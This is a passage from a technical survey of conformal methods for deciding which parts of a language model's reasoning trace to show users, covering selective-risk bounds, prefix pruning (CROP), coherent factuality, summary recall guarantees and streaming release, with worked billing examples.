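This is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But as λ rises, the loss on a sound trace falls from α to 0, while the loss on a faulty trace rises from α to 1.

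One general remedy replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. The adjusted loss never falls as λ rises, so the original proof applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this works well only if the original loss was already nearly monotone. It is useless for selective risk. Withholding a trace counts as a loss of α, so the adjusted loss on every trace is at least α. Adding the correction for the new trace then always pushes the total above the target, so the operator would never show anything.

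A second remedy, which *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares with the first, adjusts the average loss instead of the loss on each trace. The clinic would raise λ until the next threshold would put the observed selective risk above the target α. With a target of 5%, it would stop at λ = 0.10, where the observed risk is 3.3%, because the risk at the next threshold is 5.2%. But the method compares the observed risk directly with α and makes no allowance for a calibration set that understates the true risk by chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues claim only that a method of this kind controls the risk as the calibration set becomes very large.

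Angelopoulos has since derived a guarantee for selective risk that holds on average for calibration sets of any size, with an extra error term. The term depends on K, the largest number of places by which the chosen threshold moves in the ranking when someone removes one case from the data. For targets below 50%, the average loss is at most α + β, where

β = 2(1 − α)·E[K] / (n + 1)

If K averages 1, β is 0.0095 for the clinic. To convert this into selective risk, the clinic divides β by the release rate and adds the result to the target. If it shows half its traces, the selective risk could therefore be as high as 6.9% for a target of 5%. The paper's bound on selective risk leaves out this division, so it is tighter than the proof supports. K tends to be small when the score ranks cases well, but it can be large when the observed risk stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds,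 because a single trace can then move the threshold a long way.

### Confidence bounds on selective risk

The method that Angelopoulos and Bates recommend for selective classification, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough, gives a high-probability guarantee. Translated to traces, it starts with a grid of thresholds. For each one, the operator counts the m traces that it would show and the k faulty ones among them. The observed risk k/m could be low by luck, so the operator calculates an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true risk r that is still reasonably compatible with the count:

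U(λ) = the largest r for which P(k or fewer faults among m traces, if the true risk is r) ≥ δ

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, which requires the calibration traces to be independent draws from the same source as future traces. This is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

The operator then checks the thresholds in the grid from the most cautious upwards, stops the first time U(λ) exceeds α, and uses the last threshold that passed. The table applies this procedure to the clinic's 199 traces.

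| λ | Shown | Faulty | Observed selective risk | Upper bound, δ = 0.10 | Upper bound, δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |
| 0.20 | 96 | 5 | 5.2% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| 0.30 | 124 | 9 | 7.3% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 0.40 | 150 | 14 | 9.3% | 13.1% | 15.2% |

With δ = 0.10 and a target of 10%, the clinic would choose λ = 0.20. If it used the observed risk without allowing for uncertainty, it would choose 0.40.

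Stopping at the first failure matters because testing every threshold and using the highest one that passed would give the operator more chances to accept an unsafe threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates show that if all the thresholds are unsafe and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − δ)^K, where K is now the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.10, this is 88%. Tests on the same traces overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 10%.

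Stopping at the first failure avoids this problem. The operator can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This method, called fixed-sequence testing, works only if the operator chooses the grid and the order before looking at the calibration results.

The Bonferroni correction is an alternative that doesn't depend on the order. It tests each of the K thresholds with δ/K instead of δ, so the chances of a mistake add up to no more than δ. The clinic has four thresholds, so it would use the last column of the table. None of the bounds there is below 10%, so the clinic would have to show nothing.

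When risk doesn't rise steadily with λ, fixed-sequence testing can fail at an early threshold even though later ones would pass. Suppose the clinic added λ = 0.05 to the start of its grid, and that 20 traces, all sound, would be shown at this threshold. The upper bound would be 10.9%, because 20 traces are too few to rule out a risk above 10%. The clinic would stop there and show nothing, although 0.10 and 0.20 both meet the target. It should therefore start the grid at a threshold where enough traces are likely to be shown.

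### When no threshold qualifies

If the clinic wants to guarantee a selective risk of at most 5%, no threshold in the table works, even with δ = 0.10. At λ = 0.10, the observed risk is 3.3%, but there are too few traces to guarantee that the true risk is within the limit. With ten times as many traces and the same proportions, 20 of 600 would be faulty and the upper bound would fall to about 4.5%. At λ = 0.20 and above, the observed risk is over 5%, so more traces with the same proportions would not help. To show half its traces or more, the clinic would need a better score or a model that makes fewer mistakes.

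Dong and Shinnou (2026) often ran into this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their study, like *Pause and Reflect*, is about when to give an answer, not when to show a trace. They measured uncertainty with semantic entropy over ten sampled answers and set a threshold to limit the share of wrong answers among those given. For each of seven models, they randomly split the questions in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

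They compared two upper bounds. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the binomial calculation used for the clinic. The Hoeffding bound has a simpler formula:

k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

The Hoeffding bound is much looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound when errors are rare. Certifying a risk of 5% with δ = 0.10 takes at least 45 accepted answers with no mistakes under Clopper–Pearson, and at least 461 under Hoeffding.

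The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with a target of 5%. The last column is the average share of questions answered when the Clopper–Pearson bound is used.

| Model | Wrong if it always answers | No threshold, Clopper–Pearson | No threshold, Hoeffding | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 0 of 100 | 19 of 100 | 66.1% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 0 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 65.5% |
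| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 24% | 34 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 39.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 86 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.0% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | None |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the Clopper–Pearson bound yielded a threshold every time, while the looser Hoeffding bound never did on the same questions. An operator that used only the Hoeffding bound might wrongly conclude that its score was useless.

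Whether a model got a threshold depended on more than its accuracy. Llama was wrong more often than Qwen2.5-3B but always got a threshold with the Clopper–Pearson bound, presumably because its uncertainty scores better separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5-3B had nearly the same error rate (16.9% and 16.3%), yet Vicuna had no threshold in 99 of 100 splits, while Qwen had none in 34.

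Raising the limit to 10% helped most of the models. The Clopper–Pearson bound then gave a threshold in every split on both sets of questions, except for Vicuna 7B on CommonsenseQA, where 66 splits still had none.

A calibration may find a threshold partly by luck. Vicuna 13B had a threshold in only 14 splits on CommonsenseQA, and in those it averaged 5.5% wrong answers on the test questions, above the target. This is compatible with a high-probability guarantee, which counts a calibration that finds no threshold as a success. If most calibrations find no threshold, the few that do are more likely to have used a sample with misleadingly few errors. An operator shouldn't keep drawing new calibration sets until one produces a threshold.

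Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover the procedure used in their experiments. They prove the guarantee for a grid of thresholds fixed in advance, using the Bonferroni correction. Their implementation takes its thresholds from the calibration scores, uses δ without dividing it by the number of thresholds, and keeps the highest threshold that passes even if a lower one has failed. They describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but it omits the rule that testing stops at the first failure. The average error rates were still below the target in most cases.

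Finding a threshold could be harder for traces than for answers, because calibration traces take more work to label. A program can often label an answer by comparing it with a key, but someone may have to read an entire trace to be sure that it contains no wrong step. Certifying a selective risk of 5% with δ = 0.10 takes at least 45 traces below the threshold if all are sound, or 77 if one is faulty. The operator also has to label the traces above the threshold, since it doesn't know in advance where the threshold will be.

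## Releasing only part of a trace

A trace with one wrong step often contains several sound steps before it. If an operator can only show or hide the whole trace, hiding the wrong step also hides the sound ones. The operator can instead use the same calibration to decide which parts to show, and the loss then depends on whether those parts contain a fault.

### Deleting doubtful claims

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) filter answers one claim at a time. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, the software deletes those whose confidence score is below a threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new text. The most promising score came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim.

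Calibration works much as it does for whole traces, but an answer counts as a failure if any unsupported claim remains. The guarantee covers the merged text only if GPT-4 neither adds nor drops a claim while merging.

Mohri and Hashimoto hand-checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. In short biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers without unsupported claims from about 25% to about 80%. Deleting a quarter of the claims in answers to Google search queries raised that share by about 15 percentage points, as did deleting a tenth of the steps in solutions to MATH problems. The results matched the targets on average, but each threshold came from only 25 answers, and the share varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

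Biographies suit this method because a person's birthplace stays true whether or not the text mentions her job. The steps of a derivation depend on each other. Take a shorter, correct version of Lena Hart's trace:

1. Three sessions at £40 come to £120.
2. Lena is a member, so she gets 10% off.
3. The discount brings the price down to £108.
4. The £12 credit brings it down to £96.

Suppose step 2 has a risk score of 0.45, because the model had to look up her membership, and the other steps score below 0.10. With λ at 0.30, claim filtering deletes only step 2. The remaining steps are all true, but step 3 now refers to a discount that none of them justifies.

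The result could be worse if Lena's membership has lapsed and she owes £108. Someone who checks steps 3 and 4 separately will find the arithmetic right and may label both true. Deleting the false claim in step 2 would then leave a text that still leads her to £96.

### Keeping the steps that a claim depends on

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a stricter definition of a correct text. A sequence of claims y₁ to yₙ is coherently factual if every claim yᵢ follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. The people who label the data decide what counts as "follows from", since a professional mathematician needs fewer steps than a schoolchild.

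Their method first has GPT-4o draw a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. In Lena's example, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, and from step 3 to step 4. For each threshold, the software then

1. keeps the claims whose risk scores are at or below the threshold,
2. goes through them in order and deletes any claim that relies, directly or indirectly, on a missing one.

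With λ at 0.30, the method removes step 2 first, then steps 3 and 4, leaving only step 1. If the trace also contained a step confirming last month's £12 credit, the method could keep that step, because it doesn't depend on her membership.

During calibration, an answer counts as a failure if the surviving text is not coherently factual. Raising the threshold can turn a failure into a success by restoring a missing step, so this loss isn't always monotone. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore find the lowest threshold at which an answer fails and treat all higher thresholds as failures too. The guarantee holds even with a bad graph if people label the surviving texts themselves, but it can fail if they save time by labelling single claims and trusting the graph for the rest.

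On the MATH solutions that Mohri and Hashimoto had used, the method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the texts were coherently factual, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of the texts were. Claim filtering missed its targets when judged by the stricter standard of coherent factuality. Requiring coherence did not make the texts less complete. With α at 0.10, 64% of the error-free texts from each method contained a correct final answer.

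Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered texts back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. Its error rate fell from 28% without this step to 10–14%, depending on α, with coherent texts, and to 17–26% with texts from claim filtering. They suggest that coherent texts are easier to build on. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B also judged the correctness of coherent texts more accurately, but the test included no human judges.

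The weak point is the graph. GPT-4o had trouble building it for longer answers with many claims, and a commercial model's trace can be far longer than a MATH solution. For biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops.

### Keeping an unbroken opening

An operator can avoid the graph by keeping only an opening run of steps. If each step relies only on earlier ones, every step in the opening still has its support. CROP, the method of Cheung and colleagues, takes this approach. For a trace with step scores R₁ to R_T, the number of steps it keeps is

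M(λ) = the largest m for which R₁, …, R_m are all at most λ

If R₁ is above λ, CROP keeps nothing. The loss, which Cheung and colleagues call prefix contamination, is

L_λ = 1 if at least one of the first M(λ) steps is wrong, and 0 otherwise

Raising λ never shortens the opening, so a wrong step included at one value of λ is also included at every higher value. This makes the loss monotone in λ, so CROP can set λ by the same rule as for whole traces. The probability that a new trace's opening contains a wrong step is then at most α.

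The table applies this to Lena's original trace, in which step 4 is wrong. The step scores are the same as before (0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.80 and 0.10).

| λ | Steps kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 0 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1 to 5 | 1 |

The loss changes at 0.80, the highest score up to and including the first wrong step. Each faulty calibration trace has a critical score like this, and CROP needs only those scores from the labels. With the clinic's 199 calibration traces and 5% target, λ must be below the tenth-lowest critical score. If that score is 0.42 and the clinic uses a grid in steps of 0.01, λ is 0.41 and Lena's trace ends after step 3.

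Labelling also takes less work because labellers only have to read a trace in full if it is sound. If they find a mistake in step 4, they can stop there, because later mistakes don't affect the critical score.

Because CROP avoids the graph, it drops sound steps after the cut even if they don't depend on the doubtful one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested a very similar approach by replacing GPT-4o's graph with a chain in which every claim depends on all earlier ones. On MATH, the chain kept fewer claims than the graph for most values of α. It did better on FELM, a set of verbal reasoning problems, perhaps because the solutions there are more linear.

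### Openings compared with whole traces

The main benchmark for CROP contains 2,819 traces by a Llama-family model, of which 1,500 solve arithmetic expressions and 1,319 solve word problems from GSM8K. A stronger model labelled the steps, with help from automatic checks for the arithmetic. Only 402 of the traces contain a wrong step. Cheung and colleagues used 60% of the traces to train the risk scores, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

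They compared CROP with a rule that shows the whole trace or nothing. Both rules used the same risk scores, and each had its own threshold, set for the same target. The table shows the average share of steps each rule kept.

| Problems | Target risk | Whole trace or nothing | CROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.5% | 90.9% | 93.9% |
| Arithmetic | 5% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 100% | 100% |
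| GSM8K | 2.5% | 56.4% | 54.2% |
| GSM8K | 5% | 77.9% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K | 10% | 86.6% | 90.2% |

CROP kept more steps on both sets of problems at the 5% target, which Cheung and colleagues had fixed in advance. It also cut closer to the first mistake (or the end of a sound trace), with the average distance falling from 4.5% to 2.3% of the trace's length for arithmetic and from 15.9% to 11.7% for GSM8K.

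These gains are modest, and the shares are high partly because few of the traces contained a mistake. Only 8.3% of the arithmetic traces did, so both rules could show everything at a target of 10%. At a target of 5%, even random scores kept 62.0% of the arithmetic steps and 27.2% of the GSM8K steps. On PRMBench, where 96.4% of the traces contain a mistake, CROP kept only 21.8% of the steps, even when using its best score.

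Keeping the opening of a trace does not always beat keeping only whole traces, because it can release a mistake that would otherwise have been withheld. Suppose step 2 is wrong but scores only 0.10, step 5 scores 0.90, and λ is 0.50. A rule that withholds any trace with a step above λ would withhold this one, but CROP would show the first four steps, including the wrong one. To stay within the same target, CROP may therefore need a lower threshold, which cuts some sound traces short. This may have cancelled out the benefit of keeping openings at a target of 2.5% on GSM8K, although the 2.2-point difference there is small enough to be due to the random splits.

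The trade-off is clearest with a poor score. When the score used only surface features such as step length and punctuation, both rules kept about 60% of the steps in the combined benchmark. The all-or-nothing rule showed 62.0% of traces in full, while CROP showed 4.7% in full and cut almost all the others short. An operator that wants complete explanations might prefer the all-or-nothing rule in that case.

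### Why a better ranking can shorten the opening

A score with a higher AUROC ranks wrong steps above sound ones more reliably, but it doesn't always let CROP keep more of a trace. The table gives three cases from Cheung and colleagues, all with a target of 5%. The process reward model is the separate model trained to judge individual steps.

| Dataset | Score | AUROC | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
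| GSM8K | Process reward model | 0.866 | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | Process reward model plus other features | 0.881 | 63.1% |
| ProcessBench | Process reward model | 0.880 | 46.7% |
| ProcessBench | Process reward model plus other features | 0.894 | 42.4% |
| PRMBench | Surface features | 0.775 | 16.2% |
| PRMBench | Process reward model | 0.801 | 4.8% |

AUROC pools the steps of all traces regardless of order, whereas CROP stops at the first score above the threshold. In a sound trace of 20 steps, a false alarm at step 2 therefore withholds 19 steps, while one at step 19 withholds two. If their scores are equal, both false alarms affect AUROC equally.

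Cheung and colleagues prove that two scores with the same AUROC can lead to different openings. In their example, a trace has two sound steps followed by a wrong one. Score A gives the steps 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and score B gives them 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step highest, so both have an AUROC of 1. The only available thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9, and CROP has to choose 0.5 because 0.9 would keep the wrong step. At 0.5, it keeps nothing with score A and both sound steps with score B.

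The example depends on its coarse grid, since a threshold of 0.75 would keep both sound steps with either score. A coarse grid may also explain part of the PRMBench result, where only 0.6% of the openings selected with the process reward model contained a mistake, although the target allowed 5%. The experiment used thresholds from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.01, which may have been too large for scores bunched close together. An operator should therefore use a grid that suits each score and compare the scores by how long an opening each allows at the operator's own target.

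### Letting another model finish the work

CROP is meant to give a second model or a person a reliable place to restart. In one example, Adam buys $100 of rocks at $5 each and sells 60% of them at $7 each. The original trace includes the correct sales total, $84, but then subtracts it from the $140 he would have received for all the rocks, giving a loss of $56. CROP cut the trace just before that subtraction. Given the whole trace, a small DeepSeek model repeated the answer of $56. Given only the text before the cut, it subtracted $84 from the $100 Adam had spent and reached the correct answer, a loss of $16.

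Cheung and colleagues tested repair with four models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each kind of input. When the all-or-nothing rule rejected a trace, the model received only the question.

| Problems and repair model | Question only | Whole trace | Whole trace or nothing | CROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Gemma 4 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 88.7 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.5 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
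| Arithmetic, DeepSeek R1 8B | 63.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 85.0 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7 | 87.3 | 90.5 | 89.4 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 4 | 82.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 80.5 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek R1 8B | 70.0 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 73.9 |

CROP did better than every alternative in five of the eight cases. Gemma did slightly worse with it on GSM8K, and Llama did about one point worse on both sets of problems than with the all-or-nothing rule. The original traces came from a Llama-family model, so Llama may have been prone to repeat the same mistakes. When the original arithmetic answer was wrong, Llama repeated it in 74.3% of cases after reading the whole trace, 31.8% after reading the opening CROP released and 12.8% after reading only the question.

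In one case, CROP kept 14 correct steps and removed the answer and the wrong calculation, 3 × 47 + 12 = 147 (the correct result is 153). Llama then made the same mistake, but it calculated correctly when given only the question. An opening without mistakes can therefore lead a model to make one. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Llama also got 24.1% of the originally correct arithmetic answers wrong when given only the question, compared with 5.1% when given CROP's opening.

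The advantage over starting from scratch may be partly due to the limit on output length. In all four examples that Cheung and colleagues present in detail, the model given only the question was cut off at 160 or 192 tokens. With a higher limit, it might have reached more correct answers without any of the original trace.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the trace was cut before its first mistake. When the faulty traces had wrong answers, models given an opening without mistakes were about 6 percentage points more accurate than with the question alone, and about 20 points more accurate than with the whole trace. When the opening included a mistake, they were 20 points less accurate than with the question alone.

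### Showing the opening to users

Cheung and colleagues didn't test CROP as a way to decide what users see, and they warn that the guarantee doesn't prove that a particular opening is correct. A repair model works out a new answer from the opening, whereas a user would see the opening next to the original trace's answer.

The average risk also understates the risk for a user whose trace is faulty. In the combined benchmark, when a trace contained a mistake, the released opening included it about 30% of the time if the mistake came early or late in the trace, and 38% of the time if it came near the middle. CROP still met its 5% target because most of the traces had no mistakes.

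On the other hand, a cut gives users more information than a missing trace, because it shows where the software flagged a possible mistake. The published figures can be used to estimate roughly how reliable this signal was. About 14% of the traces in the benchmark were faulty. With the process reward model, 4.4% of the openings contained a mistake, so CROP must have cut at least about 10% of all traces before a real mistake. It cut about 16% in total, so at least about 60% of the cuts were in faulty traces.

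A trace that breaks off at £108 beside an answer of £120 could give Lena a useful hint that something went wrong with the credit. But she might also take the three correct steps as evidence for the answer. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether users check more carefully or trust too much. In the study by Sun and colleagues, users accepted most answers even when the rationale was flawed, which suggests that an operator shouldn't count on careful checking.

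### Stopping early and accepting single steps

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a conformal threshold while the model is still adding reasoning steps, instead of pruning a finished trace. A small trained network scores all the steps so far, and each new step adds a penalty to the score. If the penalty is large enough, the score can only rise as the reasoning grows, so once it crosses the threshold it stays above it.

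With a 10% target for the chance of keeping any false step, their method kept 34.8% of the steps on MATH and 26.9% on GSM8K. The MATH figure is much lower than the one Rubin-Toles and colleagues report at the same level. One reason may be that the method bases its threshold only on calibration problems with a false step, which makes the limit stricter than one averaged over sound and faulty traces.

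Stopping early helped when the model continued reasoning from the shortened trace. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 16.3% of its right ones to wrong ones. With pruning after the trace was complete, the figures were 12.4% and 70.4%. The comparison is hard to interpret because the reference answers came from another round of the model's own thinking. A short, reliable text may be a good starting point for further reasoning without being a good explanation for a user.

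*Conformal Risk Control for AI-Assisted Mathematical Derivations*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Patel, presents CRC-Derive, which accepts or rejects each proof step separately. The method guarantees a limit on the expected share of incorrect steps that reach the researcher. It needs a set of labelled steps for calibration, and 185 are enough by the paper's estimate. For a whole proof, it uses the Bonferroni correction to divide the total limit evenly among the steps, so a ten-step proof with a total limit of 5% would have a limit of 0.5% per step. Under the basic calibration rule, meeting that limit would require at least 199 labelled steps, even with no errors on the calibration set.

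Karuturi and colleagues also tested their method with ten machine-learning researchers, who worked on 100 derivations. With the method, the researchers reached a correct proof 41% faster than with unassisted manual review and carried forward 77% fewer mistakes. This is encouraging for expert review, but these researchers could judge and repair proofs themselves, so the result may not extend to users who can't. The comparison with unassisted review also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the calibrated threshold rather than from having any automatic check.

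### Summaries and missing content

A text can be accurate and still mislead by leaving something out. Suppose Lena reads in a summary that three sessions cost £120 and that her discount was £12. Both statements are true, but she can't tell from them that the credit is missing from her bill. Methods that only limit errors would accept this summary.

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, set a limit on omissions instead. Their method builds a summary from sentences copied word for word from the document. It gives each sentence an importance score and keeps those that score at least q. If people have marked which sentences are important, the summary's recall is

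B = important sentences in the summary / important sentences in the document

The operator chooses a minimum recall β and a failure rate α, and the method guarantees that

P(B ≥ β) ≥ 1 − α

To set q, the software finds the highest threshold that keeps the summary's recall at β or above for each calibration document. It then sorts these thresholds from low to high and sets q to the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down. With 100 documents and α at 0.10, q is the tenth-lowest threshold. A new document needs a threshold below q at most about 10% of the time.

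Suppose steps 3 and 4 are the important ones in Lena's trace, and the five steps have importance scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The summary keeps both important steps only if q is at most 0.6. When q is 0.6, the summary consists of steps 2 to 5, which include the wrong sum and Tom Hart's diagnosis. If β is 0.5, one important step is enough, so q could rise to 0.9, leaving only step 4.

Kuwahara and colleagues found that their summaries met the promised rate on news articles, scientific papers, earnings calls and two kinds of conversation. They did not test reasoning traces, where it is less clear what counts as important. A doctor and an administrator may want different details from the same clinical notes, so each needs calibration documents labelled for their purposes. From a billing trace, Lena may need only the charges and the credit, while a clinic employee may need to know which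 records the model read.

The guarantee also covers only copied sentences. Kuwahara and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite the extract so that it reads better, but note that nothing guarantees the rewrite will keep the important content. Rewriting could also introduce mistakes, so the operator would have to check the final text for missing content and errors.

Omissions need a separate guarantee because a method can satisfy any limit on errors by showing nothing. Limiting omissions moves the threshold the other way, and showing everything satisfies any such limit. Wang and colleagues calibrated their method for both goals on MATH, each with a target of 5%. The method kept 21.7% of the steps when calibrated to avoid including any false step, and 96.6% when calibrated to avoid losing any correct step.

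An operator that limits both errors and omissions may find that no threshold satisfies both limits. For example, the limit on errors might require λ to be at most 0.30, while keeping the important steps in 90% of traces requires it to be at least 0.50. A better risk score might allow one threshold to satisfy both. If it did, with failure rates of 5% for errors and 10% for omissions, a text would have at most a 15% chance of failing in at least one way.

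Step 4 of Lena's trace is both the most important step to her and wrong, so a perfect error filter would delete it and a perfect importance filter would keep it. No score can remove this conflict. The operator could show the step and mark it as doubtful, but could then no longer promise that the visible text contains no mistakes.

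## Releasing reasoning while it is still being produced

A rule that scores finished traces makes users wait until the model has stopped reasoning, which can take more than 20,000 tokens on a hard problem. An operator could instead stream the reasoning, showing each piece soon after the model writes it. The software then has to score each piece without the text that follows, and the operator can't take back anything the user has already read.

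### What streaming changes

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks replies as a model writes them, and identifies two errors specific to streaming. The classifier can stop a text that would have stayed safe, or stop an unsafe one only after the user has seen the unsafe part. The second error could occur with Lena Hart's trace. If the software shows each word immediately but checks each step only when it ends, she reads Tom Hart's diagnosis before the software flags it.

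The software can prevent this by holding text back briefly. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a filter that checks whole sentences while the model continues writing, and releases only those that pass. Checking every token would let the filter react faster, but its verdicts would be unstable because sentence fragments often lack a clear meaning. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead estimates from partial text how harmful the likely continuations are, so the software can stop before harmful text appears.

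An operator should test filters that screen reasoning as it is produced on texts that start out harmless and become harmful later. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful reply in typical datasets is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. Judging the prompt would not help it catch a diagnosis that appears midway through a reasoning trace about billing.

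### Side-by-Side Interleaved Reasoning

In *When to Think, When to Speak* (ICML 2026), Wei, Guo and colleagues train the model itself to decide when to show something. With their method, Side-by-Side Interleaved Reasoning (SxS), the model labels each segment of its output "think" (private) or "speak" (public). Both kinds stay in the model's context, so later segments can build on them. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already alternated private thinking with public intermediate answers. SxS also requires that the reasoning so far support whatever the model shows.

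SxS releases parts of the answer early, not the raw trace. The "speak" segments together form the final answer, while the "think" segments stay hidden. An answer to a maths problem often includes some working, which users might mistake for the model's reasoning. If a "think" segment contained Tom's diagnosis, Lena would see it only if the answer repeated it.

To create training data, Wei and colleagues used about 330,000 examples, each with a problem, a trace and an answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the traces and answers, and the researchers filtered them by whether the final answer was right. Software then splits each trace and answer into blocks at the blank lines. After each trace block k, GPT-OSS-120B judges how much of the answer the reasoning so far supports:

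cₖ = the largest m for which trace blocks 1 to k support answer blocks 1 to m

ℓₖ = max(ℓₖ₋₁, cₖ), with ℓ₀ = 0

An answer block can paraphrase the trace, but it fails the test if it needs a new calculation or inference. The checker is supposed to reject a block when in doubt. Each time ℓₖ rises, the software inserts the newly supported answer blocks after trace block k. At the end of the trace, it inserts any remaining answer blocks, even if the checker found no support for them.

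### The alignment on a short example

Suppose the model works out Lena's bill correctly and its answer has three blocks:

- **A:** Your three sessions cost £120.
- **B:** Your member's discount brings that down to £108.
- **C:** After your £12 credit, you owe £96.

| k | Trace block | cₖ | ℓₖ | Inserted after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three sessions at £40 come to £120. | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | Lena is a member, so she gets 10% off. | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
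| 3 | Ten per cent of £120 is £12, which leaves £108. | 2 | 2 | B |
| 4 | The £12 credit brings the bill down to £96. | 3 | 3 | C |
| 5 | Check: £96 + £12 + £12 = £120. | Not needed | 3 | Nothing |

Trace block 2 doesn't support B, because the trace has not yet calculated £108. The checker should still return 1 there, since A is still supported. In this example it returns 0 by mistake, and taking the maximum corrects the error. The software merges trace blocks 2 and 3 into one "think" segment and keeps block 5 as a final "think" segment, so that the model learns to keep checking its work.

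Taking the maximum can't correct a checker that overestimates how much of the answer the trace supports. If the checker returned 2 after the first trace block, B would appear before the model had worked out the discount, and no later result could move B back. The method also depends on the order of the answer. If the answer opened with "You owe £96", nothing could appear until after trace block 4, when the trace would support the whole answer at once.

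### Training the model to speak and to be right

The model first learns the format by imitating these examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This made it much less accurate, so Wei and colleagues followed it with reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes 16 outputs. An output earns a reward of 1 if its visible answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an output more or less likely according to its advantage:

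advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is about 1.73 for each correct output and −0.58 for each wrong one. The researchers drop groups whose outputs are all correct or all wrong, because they give no useful comparison. The reward does not depend on how early the model showed each part of the answer, or on whether its reasoning supported that part at the time.

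### Accuracy and waiting times

Wei and colleagues tested two models from the Qwen3 family on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In the table, "wait" is the average number of hidden tokens between visible segments, or before the answer if the answer is the only visible segment. The standard version finishes its reasoning before it answers.

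| Model and version | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 wait | GPQA accuracy | GPQA wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 74.0% | 16,942 | 64.0% | 6,768 |
| Standard, after reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 16,709 | 51.4% | 13,773 |
| SxS, after fine-tuning only | 50.8% | 3,522 | 23.1% | 3,864 |
| SxS, after reinforcement learning | 79.2% | 13,829 | 57.1% | 9,468 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.3% | 17,339 | 55.9% | 8,108 |
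| Standard, after reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 21,316 | 19.0% | 16,338 |
| SxS, after fine-tuning only | 38.3% | 4,035 | 13.8% | 4,995 |
| SxS, after reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 8,519 | 49.3% | 7,738 |

On AIME25, SxS worked better for the smaller model, cutting the wait by 60% and raising accuracy by 6.2 percentage points compared with the standard version. For the larger model, it cut the wait by only 17%, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower, a negligible difference on a test with 30 problems. The SxS models also had 120 more steps of reinforcement learning than the standard ones, which may explain part of the smaller model's gain.

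On GPQA-Diamond, SxS beat the standard version for both models, but the original models were more accurate than either. Training on mathematics seems to have made them worse at science, though less so with SxS. The larger original model also had a shorter wait than its SxS version, so an operator answering science questions would have had no reason to switch to SxS. The original models were also the most accurate on the paper's coding and rule-based reasoning tests.

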